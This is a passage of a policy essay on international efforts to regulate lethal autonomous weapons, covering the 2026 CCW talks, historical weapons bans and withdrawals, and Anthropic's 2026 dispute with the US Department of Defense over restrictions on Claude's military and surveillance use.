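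A government that believes the law already forbids such weapons should lose little by saying so in a non-binding document. It may have legitimate reasons to refuse, since restating a rule can subtly change it or extend it to states that never joined the treaty it comes from. The public meetings also do not show who insisted on this deletion. But the argument that existing law is enough would be more persuasive if the group had been able to agree on what that law prohibits.

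### Precision and harm to civilians

Some opponents think a treaty could lead to more civilian deaths. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the United States pointed out that one of the eleven guiding principles recognises that the technology can help armies comply with humanitarian law. Russia claims broader advantages for autonomous weapons, including greater precision, better use of sensor data, and freedom from fatigue and stress.

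Autonomy could plausibly save lives in some weapons. A missile that recognises an ambulance in its last seconds of flight and turns away would be better than one that cannot. Breaking Defense describes an American fear that a treaty would hamper such uses in the countries that comply with it, and would ignore algorithms that go wrong in other military systems.

The ICRC answers that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane wars, yet recent conflicts fought with the most advanced technology have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. The Lieber Institute's article on Russia makes the same point with figures from Ukraine, where in 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a 120 per cent rise in casualties from the year before.

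These figures are weaker evidence about autonomy than they seem, because many short-range drones have a pilot who watches through a camera until impact. The article itself describes Russian drones on fibre-optic cables, whose operators keep full control and have used them to hunt civilians deliberately. That is strong evidence that human control doesn't guarantee lawful conduct, but it doesn't show whether a machine choosing its own targets would have made more mistakes or fewer. Armies publish almost nothing about error rates in combat, so both sides are largely guessing.

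Precision is also a better argument against a total ban than against the treaty most supporters want. Under the two-tier approach, a predictable weapon that spares civilians could remain legal, though the ICRC would prohibit any weapon that targets people directly, however precise. It is harder to decide whether a weapon should count as predictable if it is accurate on average but occasionally behaves in ways nobody can explain.

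### Missiles, ship guns and the definition

The technical objections were clearest on the morning of 31 August 2026, when the expert group spent several hours on one paragraph. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records a dispute over two sentences. Under the first, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human only determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it does not count as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

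China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might cover weapons that humans do direct, such as missiles. China also argued that the talks should leave out technologies that have long existed and conventional weapons that international law already regulates. It thought too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too broad a scope would hold back future technology.

Norway saw no problem with including familiar weapons in the definition, such as close-in weapon systems (automatic guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles) and some fire-and-forget missiles (which steer themselves to the target after launch). It reasoned that the definition creates no obligations and that these weapons raise no particular concern about human control. Pakistan agreed that the definition only described what the talks were about, and that any prohibition would have to come from another part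 of the text.

This reply is reasonable as long as the later rules distinguish between a ship's gun and a drone that roams a town. A defence ministry might not want to depend on that, because once the definition covers its weapon, a future negotiation could restrict it.

Supporters of a treaty had the opposite worry, that the second sentence would exclude too many weapons. According to Brazil, it was meant to exclude ordinary fire-and-forget weapons, but it could also exclude a drone that searches for its assigned target for hours or even days. By the time the drone attacked, a school bus might be parked next to the target. Brazil therefore proposed that operators also have to choose the time and circumstances of the attack. Pakistan feared that "specific group of targets" could cover any group defined by shared characteristics, such as all tanks in an area, and that so broad an exception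 would leave the rule with little effect.

All five governments wanted the definition to mention lethality. Russia argued that the definition would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which in its view went beyond the group's mandate. China wanted to describe the weapons as designed to kill people. Norway objected that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armies can use for several purposes, and that intentions are hard to prove. If the definition depended on someone dying, nobody could know whether a weapon counted as autonomous until after it fired.

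Beyond lethality, the five had different worries about the definition. Russia wanted it to cover a system whose sensors, command equipment and weapon are in separate places. Israel feared that this would also cover outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon, and wanted to count only "integral" components. The United States proposed wording about integrated functions, which India and Israel were willing to consider. Russia called the paragraph with the two disputed sentences an elegant balance, but China wanted to delete the first of those sentences.

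The group nevertheless agreed on a definition four days later. The American delegate said that such an agreement had "long eluded us" and praised it as flexible and clear. In 2023 the State Department had cited basic disagreements among states as a reason not to negotiate, and China had made agreement on definitions a condition for negotiating. If the definition had been the main obstacle, we might expect some movement towards a treaty after September. Governments had only two months to reconsider before the Review Conference, and the definition is explicitly provisional, but those that had cited the problem did not then ask for treaty negotiations.

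### Rivals and inspection

The clearest security argument is that a state that accepted fixed limits would be at a disadvantage against enemies that did not. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) lists this as one of three arguments that recur in American statements, along with the claims that existing law is sufficient and that humans remain responsible. A treaty that all the major powers joined would remove the disadvantage if they all complied, but opponents fear that some would cheat.

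A ban on autonomous weapons would be easy to cheat on. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a rocket's range, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack may have the same body, camera and warhead as one that attacks on its own. The difference can be a few lines of code, so an army could show inspectors the version that requires approval and install the other when a war began. To prevent that, inspectors would need continuing access to software that armies guard closely, partly because an enemy who knew how it recognised targets could learn to deceive it.

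Checking how the weapons are used is somewhat more promising. States could agree to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved an attack and which functions were active, and to give them to investigators after a suspected violation. But the army under suspicion would normally hold the records, and wreckage rarely shows which mode a drone was in. A government determined to cheat could probably avoid being caught for some time.

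The objection that a treaty would be hard to verify also applies to existing law. The Lieber Institute's article on China notes that compliance rests mainly on states reviewing their own weapons, with little outside oversight, and that China and other major powers reveal little about their reviews. If difficult verification is a reason to reject a new rule, it should also lower our confidence in the old ones. The cases still differ, because a new restriction might take a useful weapon away from the states that comply, while keeping the existing rules requires them to give up nothing further.

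How much the disadvantage matters depends on what the treaty forbids. A state would lose very little by giving up weapons that attack indiscriminately or cannot be stopped, but it could lose a good deal if it had to keep an operator involved in every interception of a drone swarm. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots briefing, calls for a ban on weapons that target people, which would be a greater sacrifice for an army short of soldiers.

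None of the five governments mentioned cheating or inspection when it spoke on the morning of 31 August or at the preparatory meeting. Singapore came closest to the underlying problem when it said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. Ukraine, which is fighting a drone war, supported the draft as a basis for agreement but asked delegates to consider realistic combat scenarios. It warned that any instrument would depend on states' readiness to accept it.

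Diplomats may avoid the subject of verification because accusing one another of future bad faith would not help a meeting that needs everyone's agreement. Verification may also matter less to them than outsiders assume. Neither explanation can be confirmed from public speeches alone.

### Stigma and civilian technology

India worries that rules on weapons could damage civilian industry. It asked the group to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and pointed out that the definition refers to technological components, most of which have more peaceful uses than military ones. A camera, a navigation chip or an image-recognition program can go into a drone that inspects crops. India presented this as a concern for many countries in the global South and wanted the text to repeat a 2019 guiding principle that protects access to peaceful uses.

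The fear has some historical basis. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries tightened controls on nuclear exports, and for decades India had trouble buying technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters might likewise refuse to sell India advanced sensors if customs officials saw the sensors as parts of a banned weapon.

But the definition covers a combination of a weapon and its components, so a camera alone is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty could also state that it does not restrict civilian research. The African members of the convention took roughly this approach in a statement on 31 August, which supported negotiations but asked for rules that would not constrain lawful development, acquisition and use for legitimate defence. Their position shows that a government can share much of India's concern and still want a treaty.

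A treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join, and campaigners count on this. A military that plans to rely on autonomous weapons therefore has reason to prevent that stigma. India's statements, however, focused on civilian technology. Only its remark that states live in "different security realities" plainly refers to defence needs.

### What armies already use

Autonomous targeting is useful to armies partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a pilot and a drone. Russia has used fibre-optic cables to carry the pilot's commands instead. Software that recognises the target can also get around jamming, without a cable. Autonomy also helps when threats arrive too fast for a person to handle each one, as in defence against drones.

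Confirmed uses of full autonomy mostly involve older and more specialised weapons, such as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy and the automatic guns on warships. Evidence from Ukraine is strongest for partial autonomy. According to the Lieber Institute's article on Russia, machine vision helps drones to navigate and recognise targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack. Reuters refers to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. If a pilot picks out a truck and the drone follows it without further help, the September definition would seem to exclude the drone, because a person determined the specific target.

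Claims that drones have chosen and killed people on their own are harder to assess. Common Dreams stated in 2021 that this had already happened. That claim probably comes from a UN panel's report on Libya, which described drones programmed to attack without a data link but did not establish that they had killed anyone autonomously. Stop Killer Robots says that armies now deploy autonomous weapons in places such as Ukraine. The campaign was a little more cautious when it addressed the expert group on 31 August, citing growing reports of use and testing, including of systems that "could detect and kill people autonomously", and reports of civilian casualties.

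Stop Killer Robots also distinguishes these weapons from the broader use of military AI by the United States in Iran and by Israel in Gaza. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets. According to the Lieber Institute's article on the United States, Lavender generated tens of thousands of names in the first phase of the Gaza war, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. These details come from press investigations, and the Israeli army has disputed that account of how it uses the system.

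Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each attack. But if the reports are right, that person contributed very little to the decision. The case weakens the claim by a treaty's opponents that human responsibility is a sufficient safeguard. It also suggests that a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human approval would miss some of the most harmful uses of AI in war.

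### What the opponents accept instead

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, and lawyers must review them. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, with exceptions for some defensive systems. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute still described the 2023 version as the foundation of American policy.

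The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones may need less human attention than a munition searching a city for targets, and American officials argue that no single standard could suit both. But almost any level of judgement could be called appropriate if the mission were urgent enough. The directive bans no category of weapon, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

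In February 2023 the United States took a similar approach abroad when it presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague, at the first in a series of international summits on responsible military AI. Governments at the summit also issued a separate call to action. Breaking Defense described the US declaration as a set of non-binding principles and best practices for all military uses of AI, based on Pentagon policies. The United States was therefore asking other countries to adopt roughly what its own armed forces already did.

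| Commitment | States that endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel, Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | China, India, Russia |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China, Russia |
| Declaration in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | China, Israel, Russia, United States |

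The United States and China both endorsed the call to action in The Hague, but three years later, in 2026, neither would sign another statement without legal force. Objections to binding law cannot explain that. Governments may have disliked particular wording, or may have wanted to avoid even political pressure while they expand their use of AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes the defence scholar Michael Horowitz, who warned that multilateral talks risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

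These commitments do constrain some people. An American programme manager has to carry out the tests and obtain the approvals that the directive requires, and a missing legal review can delay a weapon. The directive has also lasted through several changes of president, unlike the Biden administration's list of forbidden AI uses in national security. Endorsing the Political Declaration could give a smaller country without its own procedures a reason to create them.

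The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the Political Declaration do little to restrain a government that has decided it wants a particular weapon. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress or an ally, and a state that ignores the Political Declaration breaks no law. No government is widely known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon because of either document.

Governments that reject a treaty because others might break it have so far preferred voluntary commitments, but these do not prevent cheating either. Rival militaries, such as those of the United States and China, cannot inspect each other's software to check how much human judgement it allows, and states can abandon voluntary commitments without breaching a legal obligation. A treaty without inspections would be just as hard to enforce at first, but it would give states a common rule to invoke when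 evidence of a violation came out.

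## Is the consensus rule the reason there is no treaty?

The consensus rule explains why the CCW did not open treaty negotiations in November 2026, when most governments at the conference wanted them. It probably does not explain why the countries that lead in autonomous weapons have accepted no binding limits. Governments have twice negotiated a treaty outside the CCW to ban a weapon that CCW members would not ban by consensus, and the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

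If the veto is the main obstacle, moving the talks to a forum that votes should produce a treaty that restrains the leading military powers, but if those powers would refuse under any rule, it should produce a treaty without them. Earlier negotiations over blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions offer a way to compare the two explanations.

### How the majority's text shrank

Løvold (2026) describes the last days in Geneva in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which wants a treaty, but his account broadly matches the news agencies' reports. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

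On the last night the majority gave up its demands one at a time. On Friday afternoon it wanted a "framework protocol". It then accepted a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that governments would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still contained an instruction to states to "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

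A majority vote early in the week would presumably have launched the negotiations. But the majority could have left at any point to negotiate somewhere else, and it chose instead to weaken its own text to keep Russia and the United States on board. Many of these governments evidently thought a treaty without those two countries would be worth much less.

### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind a soldier. The United States had tested one that mounted on a rifle, and in 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable model for sale. That October the CCW's parties adopted by consensus a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if one blinds somebody by accident.

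The major powers had several reasons to agree to ban blinding lasers. The weapon offered them little, because they could usually shoot any soldier they could see well enough to blind. Weaker enemies or terrorists could have used cheap lasers to blind their pilots, who were expensive to train. Hardly any army had deployed the weapon, so nobody had to scrap large stocks or retrain units. The idea of deliberately blinding people also disgusted the public and many officers, and the Red Cross had campaigned on that point for years. The Pentagon changed its policy shortly before the conference.

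The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all joined the protocol, although the United States did so only in 2009. A weapons ban is therefore possible under the consensus rule, at least when no government with a veto badly wants the weapon.

### Anti-personnel mines

Mines had far more military value. They cost a few dollars each, slow an attack and guard a border without tying down troops. By the 1990s armies held many millions of them. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. The new rules required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and mines scattered from the air or by artillery to destroy or disable themselves after a time. States could delay meeting some of these requirements for nine years.

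In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to draft a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They finished the text within a year, at a conference in Oslo that could decide by a two-thirds majority, and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States took part but asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, although all six accepted the weaker CCW rules.

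### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition releases dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area, which makes it useful against massed troops, vehicles and airfields. Many bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines. After the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty in 2006, Norway started a separate process. Governments settled the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. According to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*, it now has 112 parties, not including the United States, Russia, China or India.

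The CCW's parties tried again in 2011, this time with a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using most newer ones. The United States backed it, and several other large producers were ready to accept it. About fifty governments, most of which had signed the stricter 2008 ban, used the consensus rule to block it because they thought a weaker treaty would legitimise weapons they had just outlawed.

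| Weapon | Military value | Forum | Outcome | United States, Russia, China, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | CCW, 1995 | Ban on use and transfer | All joined |
| Anti-personnel mines | Considerable | CCW, 1996 | Technical limits | All joined |
| Anti-personnel mines | Considerable | Ottawa process, 1997 | Complete ban | None joined |
| Cluster munitions | High | Oslo process, 2008 | Ban on nearly all types | None joined |
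| Cluster munitions | High | CCW, 2011 | Draft failed | – |

All four powers joined the rules that CCW members adopted by consensus, and none joined the bans that other governments made without them. Changing the forum produced much stricter rules but did not bring in the states that had resisted them. The consensus rules include a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which all four powers have joined. It requires parties to clear up after fighting but bans no weapon, so it too required little change to the four powers' arsenals. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that *The Guardian* blames the consensus requirement for the absence of any new CCW weapons law in thirty years, but that claim overlooks the 2003 protocol.

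### What the bans changed

The mine ban has most clearly affected its members' stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) summarises the latest annual report by the campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize for the treaty. Members have destroyed over 55 million mines between them. Ninety-four have completed the job, and 157 of the 162 parties say they have none left. Thirty-two have cleared all their known mined land. Greece still holds a stockpile in breach of the treaty, even though it is not at war.

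The evidence from states outside the mine ban treaty is mixed. Around fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch now counts 15 states outside the treaty that produce them or keep the option open, and India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are among those that appear to be making or developing them. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia have used mines recently. For years American presidents restricted the use of mines without joining the treaty, which suggests that the stigma had some effect on a government the treaty didn't bind. But President Trump reversed those limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

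Casualty figures are a poor measure of the landmine ban's success. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, ten per cent more than in 2024. That total includes casualties from other explosive remnants as well as mines, and part of the rise came from Syrians returning to land that armies had contaminated years earlier. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

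Members of the cluster munitions convention have an even better record. Vanguardia reports that 42 of them have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Five states outside the convention used the weapons in 2025 and 2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Of the 1,063 people the weapons killed or injured in 2025, 927 were in Ukraine, where neither army is bound by the ban. Russia says the weapons are lawful and that harm comes from misusing them, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*.

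Voluntary restraint by non-members has also been fragile with cluster munitions. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new Israeli production and a three-year contract with the United States.

These figures probably overstate what the treaties achieved, because the governments most willing to join a ban are often those that need the weapon least. Some would have scrapped ageing stocks anyway. Still, many members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had real arsenals and destroyed them while the United States and Russia kept theirs.

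### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

For more than 25 years, no state left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew within about a year. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes their reason as the "security situation in our region". Their concern was Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. A small army facing a larger one can use mines to slow an invasion, and these governments did not want to give up that option while their likely enemy kept it. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, also because of Russia.

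Most of the five plan to produce or acquire mines, not just keep the option. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. The National reports that Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland wants to start producing a million mines in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire some. Human Rights Watch does not list Estonia among the countries with such plans.

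Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a state that gives notice during a war remains a member until the war ends. So in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, a step Human Rights Watch calls unlawful. It has since produced and used new mines, including 3D-printed ones and some dropped by drones. The drafters wrote the withdrawal rule for exactly this situation, but it did not stop Ukraine, whose government thought it was fighting for survival.

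Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, replies that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". She points to Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined. About 97 per cent of the states that have ever been members remain in the treaty.

That percentage is less reassuring for members with a powerful and hostile neighbour. At the start of 2025, eight parties to the treaty had a land border with Russia. Five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations, and Belarus is Russia's ally. That leaves Norway, which has kept the ban. Its decision shows that a threatened government can stay in the treaty, but most other members have never had to make that choice.

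The withdrawals are also some evidence that the treaty mattered. Poland and the others gave notice, argued for the decision in public and waited for it to take effect, rather than secretly stockpiling mines while remaining members. This exposed them to criticism and gave their neighbours warning. A prohibition that governments have to leave openly is more effective than one they can ignore, although it does little to protect civilians from mines after a withdrawal.

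The bans on mines and cluster munitions cover old weapons and have nothing to do with AI. But a frightened government seems to abandon a prohibition when it expects the weapon to help in a war it might soon have to fight, and autonomous drones fit that description well.

### Ways around the veto

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that any party may propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the other parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, he convenes a conference open to every state. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, one more than this procedure requires. According to the UN transcript, Panama said in September that Article 8 was worth exploring and pointed to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that listed it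 as an option.

A majority could start negotiations at a conference under Article 8, but one objector could still prevent their conclusion. The article requires new protocols to be adopted in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely insist on consensus again.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a UN conference that required consensus. Within a week the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined seven years later, so a major power can eventually accept a treaty adopted this way. Russia and India have not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified it. The treaty also regulates sales and doesn't ban any type of weapon, so it restricts armies less than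 the mine ban does.

Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* argued in 2023 that the Assembly would be more inclusive and could consider ethics, the spread of the weapons and international security, issues the CCW talks had neglected. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC now wants governments to act on the resolution that 163 states supported in October 2026. But states can support negotiations without agreeing on where to hold them, and some of the 163 want to stay in the CCW.

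Governments could also organise a stand-alone process, as Canada and Norway did, and this would probably be the fastest route. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months (RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*), which is about how long the cluster munitions talks took. Stop Killer Robots considers a binding treaty more important than the forum in which states negotiate it (*Will states take the next step in 2026?*, 2025). After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules outside the CCW.

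No government has publicly taken on the role that Canada and Norway played. Even the seven states with the most ambitious proposal wanted to work inside the CCW. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, spread over three sessions. The new two-year mandate also gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028 before trying anything else.

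### The warnings about fragmentation

Several delegations told the preparatory meeting in September that moving the talks to another forum would lead to separate sets of rules. India warned against parallel mandates and rules. South Korea wanted all major states in one process, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, because it could lose its veto in another forum.

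South Africa's warning is more persuasive because the country knew how well a separate process can work. In the 1990s it was one of the leading supporters of the mine ban outside the CCW. It wanted a clear negotiating mandate this time too, but it opposed moving the talks to another forum because it wanted to keep the military powers involved and thought that splitting the talks would deepen divisions.

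The failed protocol of 2011 is the best evidence for this concern. Governments that already had a strict ban on cluster munitions had good reason to reject a weaker one, and the producers ended up with no treaty limits specific to those weapons. The same could happen if a willing group of governments agreed a strong treaty on autonomous weapons and the United States and Russia later offered modest rules in the CCW. But those modest rules may never come. Twelve years of waiting for the military powers have produced no binding rules, so the willing group might lose little by going ahead without them.

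### A treaty without the main producers

A separate treaty might attract more countries with advanced arms industries than a count of the opponents suggests. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Pakistan among the states that endorsed a joint statement saying they were ready to negotiate. Pakistan never joined the bans on mines or cluster munitions, so this group extends beyond the usual supporters of disarmament.

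But their readiness has limits. Antena 3 reports that France and Germany were among the countries that opposed a binding law in November and preferred a non-binding agreement, though also that European states in general were open to a protocol. The accounts may be compatible, because the joint statement referred only to an "instrument", which need not be binding. Some of the treaty's apparent supporters might therefore withdraw once a stand-alone process made it explicit that the treaty would be binding.

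The withdrawals suggest where else support could be weak. Finland had endorsed the joint statement by November 2025, but the other four states that left the mine treaty, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, had not. These countries think they might have to stop a Russian attack with forces smaller than Russia's, and drones that resist jamming would be very useful to them.

A treaty could have considerable effects on the states that joined it. Their armies would have to give up the prohibited weapons, and if the treaty covered transfers, companies in those states could not sell the weapons to anyone, including governments outside the treaty. Members might also refuse to host such weapons or join operations that used them, which would complicate planning for an ally like the United States. The American limits on mines suggest that some non-members would also change their behaviour, at least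 for a while.

In other ways a treaty on autonomous weapons would have less evidence to rely on than the mine ban had. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could count their mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, but nobody can do that with software. Campaigners could also show the public a minefield and the people it had maimed, but they would seldom be able to prove that a drone had chosen its own target. Without such evidence, governments outside the treaty would feel less pressure, and members would find it harder to trust one another.

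How well the treaty held under threat would depend partly on how much it banned. The mine ban has no exceptions for a country that fears invasion, so Poland's only lawful way to get mines was to leave. A two-tier treaty would let Poland keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones, and probably weapons that attack tanks in open country, if commanders could predict and limit their effects. It would prevent less than a complete ban would, but Poland and its neighbours would have less reason to stay out, or to leave when a war seemed likely.

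## What happened when an AI company refused military uses?

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department cancelled the company's contracts, labelled it a security risk and moved the work to competitors that accepted broader terms. Courts have disagreed about whether the label was lawful, but none has questioned the Department's right to buy AI from other companies.

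The dispute works as a second test because there was no consensus rule. The buyer and supplier were in the same country, and no foreign government could block anything. The same contract restricted both a military use and a largely civilian one.

### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in the words of a company declaration that the court quotes.

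Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both limits on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". His description is close to the Geneva definition, although "entirely" leaves some doubt about whether it covers a drone whose crew has chosen the area and type of target.

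He gave different reasons for the two limits. He opposed the weapons because today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them and proper oversight doesn't exist yet. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Department had not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make the technology more reliable. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

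Only the surveillance limit therefore resembles the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The limit on weapons is closer to a manufacturer's warning that a product isn't ready. Anthropic would presumably drop it once the product was ready, whereas campaigners in Geneva want a more permanent limit.

Anthropic also had no way to check whether the Department kept to the terms. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. Training might make Claude refuse some requests, but the two restrictions depended on the Department keeping its word, just as a treaty without inspections depends on its parties keeping theirs.

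### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's internal AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

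The Department said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD.

If so, signing would have changed little for the Department at the time. But the two sides disagreed about what the law already forbids. Buying data in bulk is legal, so a clause that allows all lawful uses would let the Department analyse that data with Claude. No American statute bans autonomous weapons either, and the Pentagon's own directive permits them after a review. If the Department had accepted the restrictions, it would have given up the freedom to change its mind. Several governments at the Geneva talks wanted to keep the same freedom.

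Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

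Anthropic did not give way. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said it affected only customers who used Claude directly in their work for the Department.

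The negotiations had not quite ended by the morning of 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memo that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

### Who should decide?

The government argues mainly that the elected president and Congress should decide, within the law, what the armed forces may do, rather than the unelected managers of a software company. If a supplier can rule out lawful operations, military policy depends partly on its executives' opinions, which may change when new executives take over. Another supplier might object to arms deliveries to an ally, or to the defence of a particular border.

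Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's negotiators had said the Department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing a swarm of drones would hardly have time to call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly stresses the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

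Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and did not want a role in operational decisions. Its exceptions covered broad areas of use, which both sides could know in advance. It had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

The company's position on weapons is fairly easy to defend. A manufacturer knows how its product fails and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. The Department might answer that it tests models itself and is willing to take the risk, but civilians near the target would share that risk without having agreed to it. On surveillance, the government has the stronger argument about who should set limits, since a private company is a poor substitute for a legislature. That is a reason for Congress to write the rule, but it doesn't show that there should be no rule.

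The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits would be far wider than the two in the court record. Amodei's February statement also listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

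### Two laws and two verdicts

The Department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Each has ruled twice.

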